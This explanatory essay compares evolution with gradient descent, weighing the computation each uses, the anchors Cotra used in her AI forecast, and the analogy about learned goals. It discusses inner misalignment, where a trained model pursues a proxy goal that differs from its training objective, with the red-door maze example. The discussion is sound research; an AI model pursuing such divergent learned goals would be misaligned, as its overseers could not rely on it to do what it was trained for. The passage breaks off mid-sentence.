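# Evolution and gradient descent as makers of minds: what each costs, what each stores, and what the comparison says about learned goals

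## Natural selection, gradient descent and three ways of matching them

Natural selection is the change in inherited traits that occurs because some variants leave more descendants than others. Over hundreds of millions of years it produced animal nervous systems, including the human brain. Gradient descent is the method engineers use to train neural networks, including the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A program repeatedly moves every adjustable number in the network a small step in the direction that most reduces the network's error. Both processes build something intricate through many small changes, without anyone specifying the result in advance. Because natural selection produced human intelligence, people who try to forecast AI often refer to it when estimating what it takes to build a mind and what the finished mind will want.

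### The two loops

Natural selection has four stages. Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes give each individual a slightly different genome. The genome directs development, the growth of a body and brain from a single cell. During its life, the animal feeds, flees, learns and perhaps mates. Some animals leave more offspring than others, so their gene variants make up a larger share of the next generation, and the cycle repeats.

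The simplest textbook model ignores chance and gives each individual one copy of each gene. Suppose a fraction $p$ of a population carry some variant, and carriers leave $1+s$ times as many offspring as everyone else. In the next generation the fraction is

$$p' = \frac{p(1+s)}{1+ps}$$

A variant that starts at 1% of the population with a 5% advantage reaches 1.05% after one generation and 50% after about 94. For humans, at 25 years per generation, 94 generations is more than 2,300 years. The formula includes only the number of offspring, not which part of the genome helped or why. What an animal learns during its life also doesn't enter the DNA it passes on.

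The loop of gradient descent is prediction, error, gradient, update. The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, or weights. The gradient states, for each parameter, how fast the error would rise if that parameter rose slightly. The update moves every parameter the other way:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $L$ for the error (the "loss") and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

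Suppose a model predicts $wx + b$, where $w$ and $b$ are its two parameters, and it has one training example, in which $x$ is 2 and the right answer is 7. If $w$ starts at 1 and $b$ at 0, the model predicts 2, which is 5 too low, and the squared error is 25. The gradient is $2 \times (-5) \times 2 = -20$ for $w$ and $2 \times (-5) = -10$ for $b$. With a learning rate of 0.05, gradient descent raises $w$ by 1 and $b$ by 0.5.

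| Updates so far | $w$ | $b$ | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 25 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 5.75 | 1.56 |
| In the limit | 3 | 1 | 7 | 0 |

Language models have billions of parameters instead of two. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient at once, using only a small multiple of the compute needed to run the model, so training can use a single error to adjust every parameter by its own amount. Natural selection has no equivalent step. Mutations occur without regard to whether they help, and each is tested only by how the organisms that carry it survive and reproduce.

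Most of a language model's training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, which scores the outcome of the model's behaviour without showing it the right answer. Reinforcement learning still uses gradients, but its feedback is much more like a count of offspring than pretraining's is.

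### What people infer from the comparison

One inference is that if natural selection had to search for a very long time before it reached human intelligence, the computation in that search might indicate how much an artificial search would need. One estimate puts evolution's computation at $10^{41}$ arithmetic operations (FLOP).

The other inference concerns goals. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, an organism's success in spreading copies of its genes through its own offspring and through relatives. Yet few people care about the frequency of their genes, and many use contraception. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a critical essay, summarises the reasoning in three steps: evolution is like the loss function on which engineers train a model; humans do not want to minimise that loss; therefore AIs will not want to minimise theirs. The essay objects that evolution is not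 a person and has no goals, but concedes that this is no fundamental obstacle, since fitness can be treated as a score. The weak step is the inference from humans to AIs, because one case proves that selecting for a thing can produce a mind that wants something else, but not that training always does so.

*The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, shows more clearly where the two camps disagree. The optimist agrees that a mind need not want whatever raised its score, but thinks engineers can learn to predict which goals a given training setup will produce. The optimist argues that evolution was a poor trainer because its feedback was so sparse, whereas a language model trains on billions of examples of exactly what to output. The pessimist replies that developers then put the same model through reinforcement learning. They also disagree about what humans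 were selected for. The optimist describes the task as mating, hunting, finding allies and avoiding disease, and says people ended up wanting roughly those things. The pessimist replies that those wants tracked fitness only while living conditions stayed the same.

### Training objective and learned goal

The vocabulary for this dispute comes largely from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). They distinguish what a system was shaped to do from what it pursues, if anything. A designer shapes a bottle cap to keep water in, but the cap pursues nothing. A network, however, might search through possible plans and pick those that rank highest by some internal criterion. Hubinger and colleagues call that criterion the mesa-objective (*mesa* from the Greek for "below") and the training score the base objective.

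*Training objective* and *learned goal* are plainer names. The training objective is the score that training increases, whether or not the system cares about it. The learned goal is what the system steers towards, as shown by its behaviour or internal workings. "Learned goal" is a little broader than "mesa-objective", because a system can steer reliably towards something without searching through plans.

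The two can differ because training scores behaviour. Suppose, as Hubinger and colleagues do, that an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores. If the agent is later placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may competently head for the wrong thing. Redness was a proxy, something that went along with the training objective during training but may not do so later. The two-parameter model has the same ambiguity. Its single example requires only that $2w+b=7$, so $w=3.5$ with $b=0$ fits as well as $w=3$ with $b=1$. At $x=10$, the first pair predicts 35 and the second predicts 31.

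More data can settle cases like these, but Hubinger and colleagues argue that proxies might still prevail because they require less reasoning. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, but a child who feels pain can avoid the injury without that calculation.

### Three matchings

Whether any of this applies to AI depends on how we match the parts of natural selection to the parts of gradient descent. Writers use at least three matchings, often without saying which.

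| | Matching A | Matching B | Matching C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection stands for | training | engineers' choice of architecture and reward | pretraining |
| The genome stands for | the trained weights | the training code | the pretrained weights |
| A lifetime stands for | running the finished model | training | in-context learning |

In-context learning is a model's adaptation to what is in its prompt, with no change to its parameters.

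Hubinger and colleagues use matching A, in which evolution is the trainer and brains are the trained systems with goals of their own, but they don't rely on it heavily. In a footnote, they call it "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and warn that it will not survive intense scrutiny. Its main defect, they say, is that evolution has to specify the brain through "the information funnel of DNA", whereas gradient descent directly changes the weights, where the model's knowledge is stored. The funnel also affects which goals can be specified. Early humans had no way of discovering DNA, so a desire to spread it would have needed an innate model of heredity, which the genome would have had to encode. Language models are trained on plenty of text about how people train language models, so they don't face the same obstacle to representing their training objective, though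 a model can know what its training rewards without wanting it.

Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to matching A on grounds of timing. A brain takes billions of learning steps between one round of selection and the next, and then the animal dies and what it learned is lost. Gradient descent has no such reset, because each update starts from the weights that the previous one left.

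Matching B comes from Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence). Byrnes compares the human genome to the code repository for training a game-playing agent, within-lifetime learning to the training run, and an adult to the trained agent. Engineers play the role of evolution. He argues partly from size. The genome holds less than a gigabyte while the neocortex has more than 100 trillion synapses, so almost everything a person knows must come from within-lifetime learning. He later granted that counting synapses overstates what a brain stores, but thinks the conclusion holds. He also argues that automated search suits programs that are very complicated but need little compute to run, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms need a lot of compute and rest on fairly simple principles, so he expected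 humans to go on designing them.

Commenters on the post objected that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could already learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, though nobody had programmed that ability. Byrnes replied that GPT-3 could not keep expanding its knowledge without further training, if only because its prompt had a finite length. He called this the weakest part of his case, and it has held up least well. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models with a million-token context are very good at learning and adapting within it.

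Matching B has other faults. Engineers, unlike evolution, have foresight and can inspect a bad result before they change the reward. A newborn brain also has far more structure than an untrained network, which, as Amodei noted, starts from random weights. Still, B seems the better guide to how goals form because it compares learning with learning. Under B, the question is whether adults want what their innate rewards, such as sweetness and relief from pain, reinforced, rather than whether people want genetic fitness. That isn't reassuring in itself, since Byrnes expects "very difficult inner alignment problems" (gaps between training objective and learned goal) under either picture.

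The best-known statement of matching C is in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), an interview that Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, gave to Patel. Karpathy called pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point from which reinforcement learning can work. Patel added the other half of the matching, that in-context learning resembles learning within a lifetime. Karpathy agreed only in part, because in-context learning may itself run something like gradient descent inside the network. Patel also objected that evolution supplies an algorithm for finding knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge. Karpathy answered that pretraining does both, and that models might be better off with less of the knowledge.

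Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) tested matching C experimentally in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*. In biology, plasticity lets one genome produce different traits in response to cues. Water fleas, for example, grow a protective helmet when they detect a predator's chemicals. Theory predicts plasticity where conditions fluctuate and cues are reliable, and fixed traits where conditions are stable. The researchers trained small four-layer transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict points on a sine curve and to label handwritten characters. They varied how fast the right answers changed during training and how reliable the examples in the prompt were. Then they gave each model prompts that contradicted what was stored in its weights, and measured whether it followed the prompt or the weights.

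The prediction mostly held. Models relied more on their weights when tasks were stable, and more on the prompt when tasks changed and prompts were reliable. But when the character labels in the prompt were always right, models kept using the prompt even though the task never changed. Biologists would expect the resources needed to maintain plasticity to count against it in that case. Ku and colleagues suggest that maintaining it takes a transformer almost no resources, or that memorising the labels is hard. The parallel therefore has some use in predicting where a model stores a skill, but the experiment did not test goals.

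In his conversation with Patel, Amodei says that none of the stages line up exactly. He places pretraining somewhere between human evolution and human learning, and in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning. He is probably right, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about relative computation. Under matching A, we would compare a training run with the computation of all evolution, and under matching B with that of one brain growing up, which is smaller by many orders of magnitude.

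### Four quantities

Efficiency can be measured in computation (counted in FLOP), number of examples, bits of feedback per example or calendar time. A process can be efficient by one measure and inefficient by another.

Pretraining provides a lot of feedback. If a model gave the correct next token probability $p$, seeing that token supplies $-\log_2 p$ bits. For an untrained model choosing among 100,000 tokens, that is about 17 bits, and the amount falls as the model improves. Patel's example in the Karpathy interview was Llama 3, an open model from Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the 70-billion-parameter version needed about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

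Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail score yields at most one bit of information per attempt, and it reaches that maximum only when the model passes half the time. At a 1% pass rate, the average is 0.08 bits. An attempt at a hard task can take a million tokens, so Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that RL yields around a millionth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

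Yet reinforcement learning on language models works, and quickly. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, reports strong gains in as few as ten updates. Its explanation is that the few bits from reinforcement learning all concern success at the task, while most of pretraining's bits concern incidental details of text. The model is also already close to succeeding when this training begins; the essay accepts that so little information could never teach a language from scratch. Even ten updates can take a lot of computation. If each used 1,000 attempts of 100,000 tokens, the model would generate a billion tokens to collect at most 10,000 bits.

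Natural selection gets even less feedback per example, since a whole life yields little more than a number of offspring. It makes up for this by testing many lives. In a population of 10,000, the variant with the 5% advantage needs 94 generations, or about 940,000 lives, to go from 1% to half of the population, although the same lives test many other variants too. How long this takes depends on the length of a generation, and bacteria that divide every half hour need only two days. Engineers searching for learning algorithms also face a time limit. Byrnes estimates that if every candidate had to build up its knowledge from nothing for weeks or months before anyone could score it, an automated search would collect only dozens of bits, enough to tune a few settings of a design that humans had already worked out.

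## How much computation animal evolution used

The estimate of $10^{41}$ FLOP comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra wanted to know when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computation that would take, so she estimated the computation in processes that had already produced human intelligence, along with some hybrids of biology and existing neural networks. She called these six reference points anchors, and the evolution anchor is the largest.

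### Mostly worms

Cotra multiplies the time since the first neurons by the computation that all living nervous systems do each second. Nearly all animals have neurons, so she dates the first ones to when animals split from the rest of complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is $1.9 \times 10^{16}$ seconds, which she rounds to $10^{16}$.

For the rate she starts with nematodes, a phylum of tiny worms. Between $10^{20}$ and $10^{22}$ of them are alive at any moment, and she takes the middle value. The best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses, so she credits each worm with $10^4$ FLOP per second:

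$$10^{21}\ \text{worms} \times 10^{4}\ \text{FLOP/s} = 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

$$10^{16}\ \text{s} \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP/s} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Large brains add little to the total because they are too rare and too recent. At Cotra's figure of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, a human brain does as much computation as 100 billion nematodes. Seven billion people therefore do $7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP per second, nearly as much as all the nematodes. But there have been billions of people for only a couple of centuries. Before farming there were fewer than ten million (Shulman and Bostrom 2012, *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*), and ten million brains do only a thousandth as much computation as the nematodes. A million years at that rate adds $3 \times 10^{35}$ FLOP, or about three millionths of the total.

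Insects may have more neurons in total than nematodes. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of insects at $10^{19}$. If every insect had the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, insects would have $10^{24}$ neurons in total, against roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ for nematodes. But Shulman and Bostrom deliberately assumed a high number of neurons per insect. They add that most small insects may have only a few thousand, in which case nematodes would have more in total. Either way, the total changes by perhaps a factor of ten, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

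For their own estimate, they round the world's neurons up to $10^{25}$ and ask how fast a computer would have to be to simulate a billion years of neural activity in one year. They get $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$ FLOP per second, depending on how much detail each simulated neuron needs. The low end looks like a mistake, since their inputs multiply to about $10^{34}$. Over a year, $10^{34}$ FLOP per second comes to $3 \times 10^{41}$ FLOP, close to Cotra's figure, while the most detailed neuron models give about $3 \times 10^{51}$. The total therefore depends far more on the level of detail than on the number of animals.

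### One human lifetime

Cotra also estimates how much computation one person's brain does while growing up. A brain that runs at $10^{15}$ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, about 32 years, does $10^{24}$ FLOP. The evolution figure is $10^{17}$ times larger, so a forecast depends heavily on which of the two counts as the "training" of a human mind.

She didn't expect $10^{24}$ FLOP to be enough for a transformative model. Existing systems already needed far more experience than a person gets. She estimated that GPT-3 had trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Human technologies also tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to manufacture than their natural counterparts, and babies may inherit useful expectations about faces, language and physics. She therefore multiplied by 1,000, "somewhat arbitrarily",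 to reach $10^{27}$. Then she gave less probability to amounts that companies could already have afforded, since nobody had built transformative AI with them, and this moved the median to $10^{28}$.

The figure for the human brain is very uncertain. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, note that the study Cotra relied on lists estimates from $10^{12}$ to $7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP per second. The lifetime estimate is directly proportional to this figure. The evolution estimate is less affected by this uncertainty because it depends on worms, but it also assumes that a synapse does about one operation per second.

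### The cost of a world to live in

Cotra's sum leaves out the environment that neurons respond to. Nuño Sempere (2022) argues in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra's report* that rerunning evolution would require computing the animals' surroundings as well as their brains, just as a program that learns Go must keep track of the board. He doesn't know how detailed the surroundings would have to be. The video game Minecraft needs about $5 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP per second, whereas a whole planet with a realistic atmosphere might be too much for any existing supercomputer.

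Ahuja and Schmidt estimated that running Minecraft for a billion years would take $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, and that simulating the atmosphere for as long, at the resolution of existing models, would take $4 \times 10^{29}$. Both are negligible compared with $10^{41}$. However, one Minecraft world can't hold $10^{21}$ worms, so the estimates show only that simulating a single coarse environment takes little compute.

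A commenter on Sempere's post argued that if the brains take $10^{25}$ FLOP per second, adding $4 \times 10^{24}$ for the environment would not change the order of magnitude. Spread over the Earth's surface, that addition gives every ten-metre square about $10^{12}$ FLOP per second, roughly the output of a good graphics card, which seems like plenty for physics at the scale of a large animal. Divided among the worms, it gives each one only 4,000 FLOP per second. Giving every worm a modest graphics card would raise the total to $10^{48}$. The disagreement is therefore about whether the surroundings of very small animals have to be detailed, and the commenter thought they did not. Sempere doubted that the world could be divided so neatly into squares, since animals and weather cross the boundaries.

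The highest figure Ahuja and Schmidt found is $10^{60}$ FLOP, from a blogger who argues that a simulation of evolution must model molecules because mutation acts on DNA. They object that the blogger multiplies by an arbitrary factor of a million to account for other species and the environment, and assumes one operation per atom per second, which is probably far too few. Shulman and Bostrom instead expect that an artificial environment designed to test reasoning would work better than a copy of nature and take much less computation.

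"Anchor" can mean two things here. As an estimate of the computation nervous systems did, $10^{41}$ isn't affected by how much computation it would take to simulate rain, because nature didn't have to simulate it. As an upper limit on the computation needed to evolve intelligence on a computer, it could be many orders of magnitude too low. Cotra mentions that simulating the DNA of the earliest animals might take more computation than simulating their few neurons. She left the estimate unchanged partly because engineers could also improve on evolution in obvious ways, and she treated the two corrections as offsetting each other, which she more or less admits is a guess. Sempere thought his objection should change most readers' expectations about AI by 10% at most.

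### Limits from energy

Computation takes energy, so the energy reaching the Earth limits how much computation can have happened here. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at temperature $T$ takes at least $kT\ln 2$ joules, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. Ahuja and Schmidt set out a calculation by Ege Erdil, which starts with the $4 \times 10^{24}$ joules that the Earth absorbs and radiates away each year. At 3 kelvin, the temperature of deep space, that would be enough energy to erase about $10^{47}$ bits.

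Erdil then makes several deductions:

- two orders of magnitude because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin
- two or three because one FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures
- four or five because physical systems don't reach Landauer's minimum
- two or three because most of the energy has nothing to do with evolution

This leaves roughly $10^{36}$ FLOP per year, or $10^{45}$ over a billion years. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) also gives $10^{45}$ as Cotra's evolution anchor, but the figure in her report is $10^{41}$.

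Ahuja and Schmidt replace Landauer's minimum with the efficiency of a human being, reasoning that the average joule of sunlight can't have done more computation than a joule in a person. This gives an upper bound of $6 \times 10^{40}$ FLOP if they count only the energy the brain uses, and $2 \times 10^{40}$ if they count all the food a person eats. Their bound from Landauer's principle is $6 \times 10^{46}$, about a million times higher. If the bounds based on human efficiency are right, Cotra's estimate is slightly too high.

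I'm not going to lean on them, because the arithmetic doesn't obviously work.

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so at $10^{15}$ FLOP per second it does $5 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, a billion years of sunlight would power $2 \times 10^{47}$ FLOP, more than a million times the published bound. Ahuja and Schmidt don't explain the gap in their written account, and it could come from further deductions or from a mistake. Cotra's $10^{25}$ FLOP per second would need about two millionths of the sunlight the Earth absorbs at the same efficiency, so the energy supply easily permits her figure but does little to narrow it down.

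### Whether evolution was lucky

Even with an exact count, we wouldn't know whether $10^{41}$ FLOP is normally enough to evolve human-level intelligence or was enough once, by luck. In one possibility Shulman and Bostrom describe, a smooth path leads from simple nervous systems to human-level intelligence, and most planets with life get there. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one such planet in $10^{1000}$ does. Either way, anyone asking the question lives on a planet where evolution succeeded, so we can't tell which possibility is true from its success on Earth alone.

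How damaging this is depends on how to reason from one's own existence, which philosophers haven't settled. Under the self-sampling assumption, you treat yourself as a random draw from the observers who actually exist. All evolved observers find that evolution produced intelligence on their planet, so finding this yourself is no evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Under the self-indication assumption, you should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. There are vastly more observers if intelligence evolves easily, so your existence strongly supports that hypothesis. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this almost settles the question before anyone looks at the biological evidence, which some people will find hard to accept.

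Without the self-indication assumption, only facts that our existence didn't guarantee are useful evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve. Octopuses, for example, solve problems with brains that evolved separately from ours, and humans could have existed without clever octopuses. Cases like this suggest that at least some of the steps to intelligence are repeatable. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that intelligence could still be extraordinarily hard to evolve, but that the evolutionary record rules out many particular explanations of why it would be.

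Timing is also evidence about how much luck evolution needed. The economist Robin Hanson models the path to intelligence as a series of hard steps, each of which would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets that complete them all in time, the steps are spaced roughly evenly, which for Earth means gaps of around 300 million years. Ahuja and Schmidt report Erdil's argument that the abilities most relevant to general intelligence appeared within the last ten million years, far too quickly to have included a hard step. If those are the abilities engineers have to reproduce, the estimate of evolution's computation needs no correction for luck.

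If they aren't, the $10^{41}$ figure must be corrected upwards. In Hanson's median scenario, only one planet in $10^{20}$ produces a civilisation that expands into space, but the correction is much smaller than a factor of $10^{20}$, because with $n$ hard steps the chance of finishing within time $T$ grows as $T^n$. With six steps, Hanson's central estimate, a single planet would need about $10^{20/6}$, or 2,000, times as long for success to become likely. With three steps, it would need about five million times as long. Erdil expects the correction to be within six orders of magnitude, which would put the evolution figure at $10^{47}$ or less. All of this depends on Hanson's model, for which Earth is the only data point.

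### Comparing a search with a training run

Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), an online discussion, notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning. One participant adds that the largest models could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models.

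$$\frac{10^{41}}{10^{26}} = 10^{15}$$

By Cotra's estimate, animal evolution used at least a quadrillion times as much computation as training one of these models. The world's nematodes perform $10^{26}$ FLOP, enough to train one, every ten seconds. But training one still takes up to 100 times as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up.

Cotra's figure covers an entire search, including every lineage that died out or never became intelligent. That search also had to find a learning algorithm, which a training run has from the start. McCandlish's figure covers the training of one model, after Anthropic had learned what to train from years of experiments. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that gradient descent is a quadrillion times more efficient than natural selection. A fair comparison would also count the experiments, the earlier models and the work of the engineers who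 designed the network and the training method.

The training data is a larger omission. A language model learns from text that people wrote, so it inherits the results of a great deal of human thinking. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived. If each had lived for 32 years, their brains would have done about $10^{35}$ FLOP in total, a billion times the computation in the training run. Most of that thinking had nothing to do with discovery, and people wrote down only a small part of it. But evolution had produced the brains that did this thinking, so in a sense the model also inherits the results of evolution's $10^{41}$ FLOP.

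Evolution's total is inflated in other ways. Shulman and Bostrom observe that natural selection wasn't directed at intelligence. Much of it acted on contests between immune systems and parasites, and evolution kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Bigger brains also need more food and take longer to mature, so selection often worked against them. An engineer running an evolutionary search could avoid much of this, which they say might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Cotra adds that populations were as large as their habitats could support, probably far larger than the search needed, and that chance often decided which animals reproduced.

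A controlled comparison would give both methods the same network and the same task, which is possible with evolution strategies but not with the history of life. The ratio does support a weaker claim that Cotra made in 2020. AlphaStar used about $10^{23}$ FLOP, less than a second of evolution's computation, yet it could do far more than the jellyfish-like animals that evolution began with. Once people exist to design the learner and supply its data, building a capable system requires far less than $10^{41}$ FLOP.

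### How the forecast fared

Cotra combined six anchors, weighting each by how likely she thought it was to describe the computation a transformative model would need with 2020 methods.

| Anchor | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | $10^{31}$ | 20% |
| Brain-sized computation, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | 10% |
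| Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback after months or years | $10^{38}$ | 15% |
| Evolution | $10^{41}$ | 10% |
| More than any anchor | not estimated | 10% |

She then projected how quickly spending, hardware and training methods would improve. *grokking bioanchors*, Epoch AI's guide to the report, summarises the result as a probability of about 8% that transformative AI would be affordable by 2030 and 47% by 2050, with a median of 2052.

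Alexander judges that the 2050s no longer look plausible and traces most of the error to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but later data from Epoch AI, a research group, put the improvement at 200%. Together with faster growth in the computation itself, this meant that "effective compute" (computation adjusted for better methods) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. GPT-3 took around $10^{23}$ FLOP, so a requirement of $10^{35}$ was twelve orders of magnitude away in 2020. Closing that gap would take about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one.

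The 30% came mainly from a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra lowered this figure because she thought researchers would make faster progress on a narrow benchmark than on a transformative system. She should have raised it because, as Alexander explains, matching an old system on an easy task leaves little room for improvement, while frontier methods had plenty. Cotra had written that this was the part of the model she had spent the least time on. When the analyst John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into a 2023 extension of her model, the forecast moved to 2030.

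McCandlish's figure fits this diagnosis. If training a frontier model in 2026 can take less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, it uses at most about 1,000 times as much computation as training GPT-3 did, and much of the improvement since GPT-3 must have come from better methods and data.

Critics at the time had mostly attacked the anchors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach because he expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander replies that no such paradigm had appeared by 2026, though Yudkowsky was right that AI would arrive sooner than Cotra forecast. The blogger Nostalgebraist came closer to the actual fault by arguing that an elaborate model could depend on one or two weakly supported numbers.

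The evolution anchor wasn't one of those numbers. Alexander finds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, and that keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with feedback within hours or days would barely have changed the forecast. The forecast's error is therefore almost no evidence about whether $10^{41}$ is a good estimate of the computation animal brains have done.

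## One network trained by evolution strategies and by gradients

Evolution strategies train a network by making many randomly altered copies of it, scoring each copy and shifting the parameters towards the copies that scored well. Researchers can train the same network by gradient descent, which allows a controlled comparison that isn't possible with the history of life. The mathematics connecting evolution strategies to gradients comes partly from biology, where selection on inherited traits also follows a gradient, that of fitness.

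### Lande's equation

The one-gene formula for natural selection already contains a slope. Subtracting $p$ from both sides gives the change in the variant's frequency over one generation:

$$p' - p = p(1-p)\times\frac{s}{1+ps}$$

The first factor is the variance, which is greatest when half the population carries the variant and zero when everyone or nobody does. The second is the slope of the logarithm of mean fitness, or how steeply average success rises as the variant spreads. The variant with the 5% advantage gained so little in its first generation because it started at 1%, where the variance is small. At 50%, it gains 1.2 percentage points per generation.

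Lande's equation, named after the biologist Russell Lande, has the same form for many traits at once:

$$\Delta\bar{z} = G\beta$$

Here $\Delta\bar{z}$ lists the change in each trait's average value over one generation. The diagonal entries of the matrix $G$ are the heritable variation in each trait, and the other entries are the covariances, which measure how far traits are inherited together. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) explains that the selection gradient $\beta$ points in the direction of steepest ascent on the fitness landscape.

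Suppose selection favours deer that are both faster and heavier, but genes for speed tend to reduce weight. With both traits measured in standard deviations, one generation might look like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.4 & -0.3\\ -0.3 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\ 0.1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.05\\ -0.01\end{pmatrix}$$

Speed rises by 0.05 standard deviations, but weight falls by 0.01 even though selection favours heavier deer. Plain gradient descent uses a single learning rate in place of $G$. With a rate of 0.4, it would raise speed by 0.08 and weight by 0.04.

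Mallard, Afonso and colleagues (2023), in *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution*, tested the equation on the worm *C. elegans*. They kept three populations of about 10,000 worms, raised the salt in their surroundings for 35 generations and then held it steady for 15. They measured body size and the rates at which worms switched between resting, crawling forward and crawling backward. Selection measured in the ancestral population predicted the overall direction of change after 50 generations, especially when measured in salty conditions. Individual traits sometimes moved against selection, as weight does in the deer example. In high salt, one combination of traits accounted for about three quarters of the ancestral worms' genetic variation, and it only partly lined up with the direction selection favoured.

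### Drift and fitness that depends on others

The equation assumes an infinite population. In a finite one, chance also changes the frequencies, a process called genetic drift. If 100 individuals each carry one copy of a gene and half have the favoured variant, drift typically shifts its frequency by 5 percentage points per generation, compared with 1.2 points from selection. With 10,000 individuals, drift shifts it by about half a point. Mallard and colleagues list other ways the prediction can go wrong: selection may act on a correlated trait that nobody measured, and $G$ itself changes as populations evolve.

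A different problem arises when an animal's fitness depends on what the others do. Svensson and Connallon (2018) give a model with two genotypes in *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*. Suppose, for example, that peaceful animals always leave 8 offspring, while aggressive ones leave $10-5p$, where $p$ is the fraction of the population that is aggressive.

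| Aggressive fraction | Offspring per aggressive animal | Offspring per peaceful animal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 (for the first one) | 8 | 8.0 |
| 20% | 9 | 8 | 8.2 |
| 40% | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |

Aggression spreads until it reaches 40%, because until then an aggressive animal does better than a peaceful one. But mean fitness peaks when aggression is at 20%, and as selection pushes aggression from 20% to 40%, mean fitness falls back to where it began. Training on a fixed set of examples has no counterpart to this, though training a game-playing program against copies of itself does.

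### When selection follows the gradient

Under strict conditions, selection follows the gradient on average. Suppose a parent with genome $\theta$ produces a mutant with genome $\theta+m$, where $m$ is tiny. The difference in their fitness is the gradient multiplied by $m$, and the mutant's chance of replacing the parent rises with that difference. If mutations are equally likely in every direction, each one that points to one side of the gradient has a mirror image on the other side that is just as likely to succeed. The sideways parts cancel, so the average step is straight up the gradient.

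This argument assumes that the fitness function never changes, that the genome has a fixed number of continuously adjustable quantities, and that mutations are tiny and have no preferred direction. It also assumes either that each mutation spreads or dies out before the next arises, or that the whole population interbreeds, so that each mutation succeeds or fails by its own effect on fitness. Real organisms meet none of these conditions exactly. DNA, for example, changes by discrete letters and by the copying or loss of whole stretches.

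Even when the conditions hold, the randomness differs. In ordinary training it comes from which examples the program draws. If every example pushes two parameters the same way, they move together, whereas random mutations would change them independently. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, by Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, establishes a similar equivalence in the limit between one class of evolutionary algorithm and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a sample of the data. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) notes that their algorithm doesn't track how the covariances evolve, so it can't reproduce more elaborate optimisers such as Adam, a standard method for training language models.

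Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, includes those optimisers by starting from the Price equation. This is an identity that splits any change in a population's average into two parts: some variants leave more copies than others, and the variants themselves change. From it Frank derives a general form for an update:

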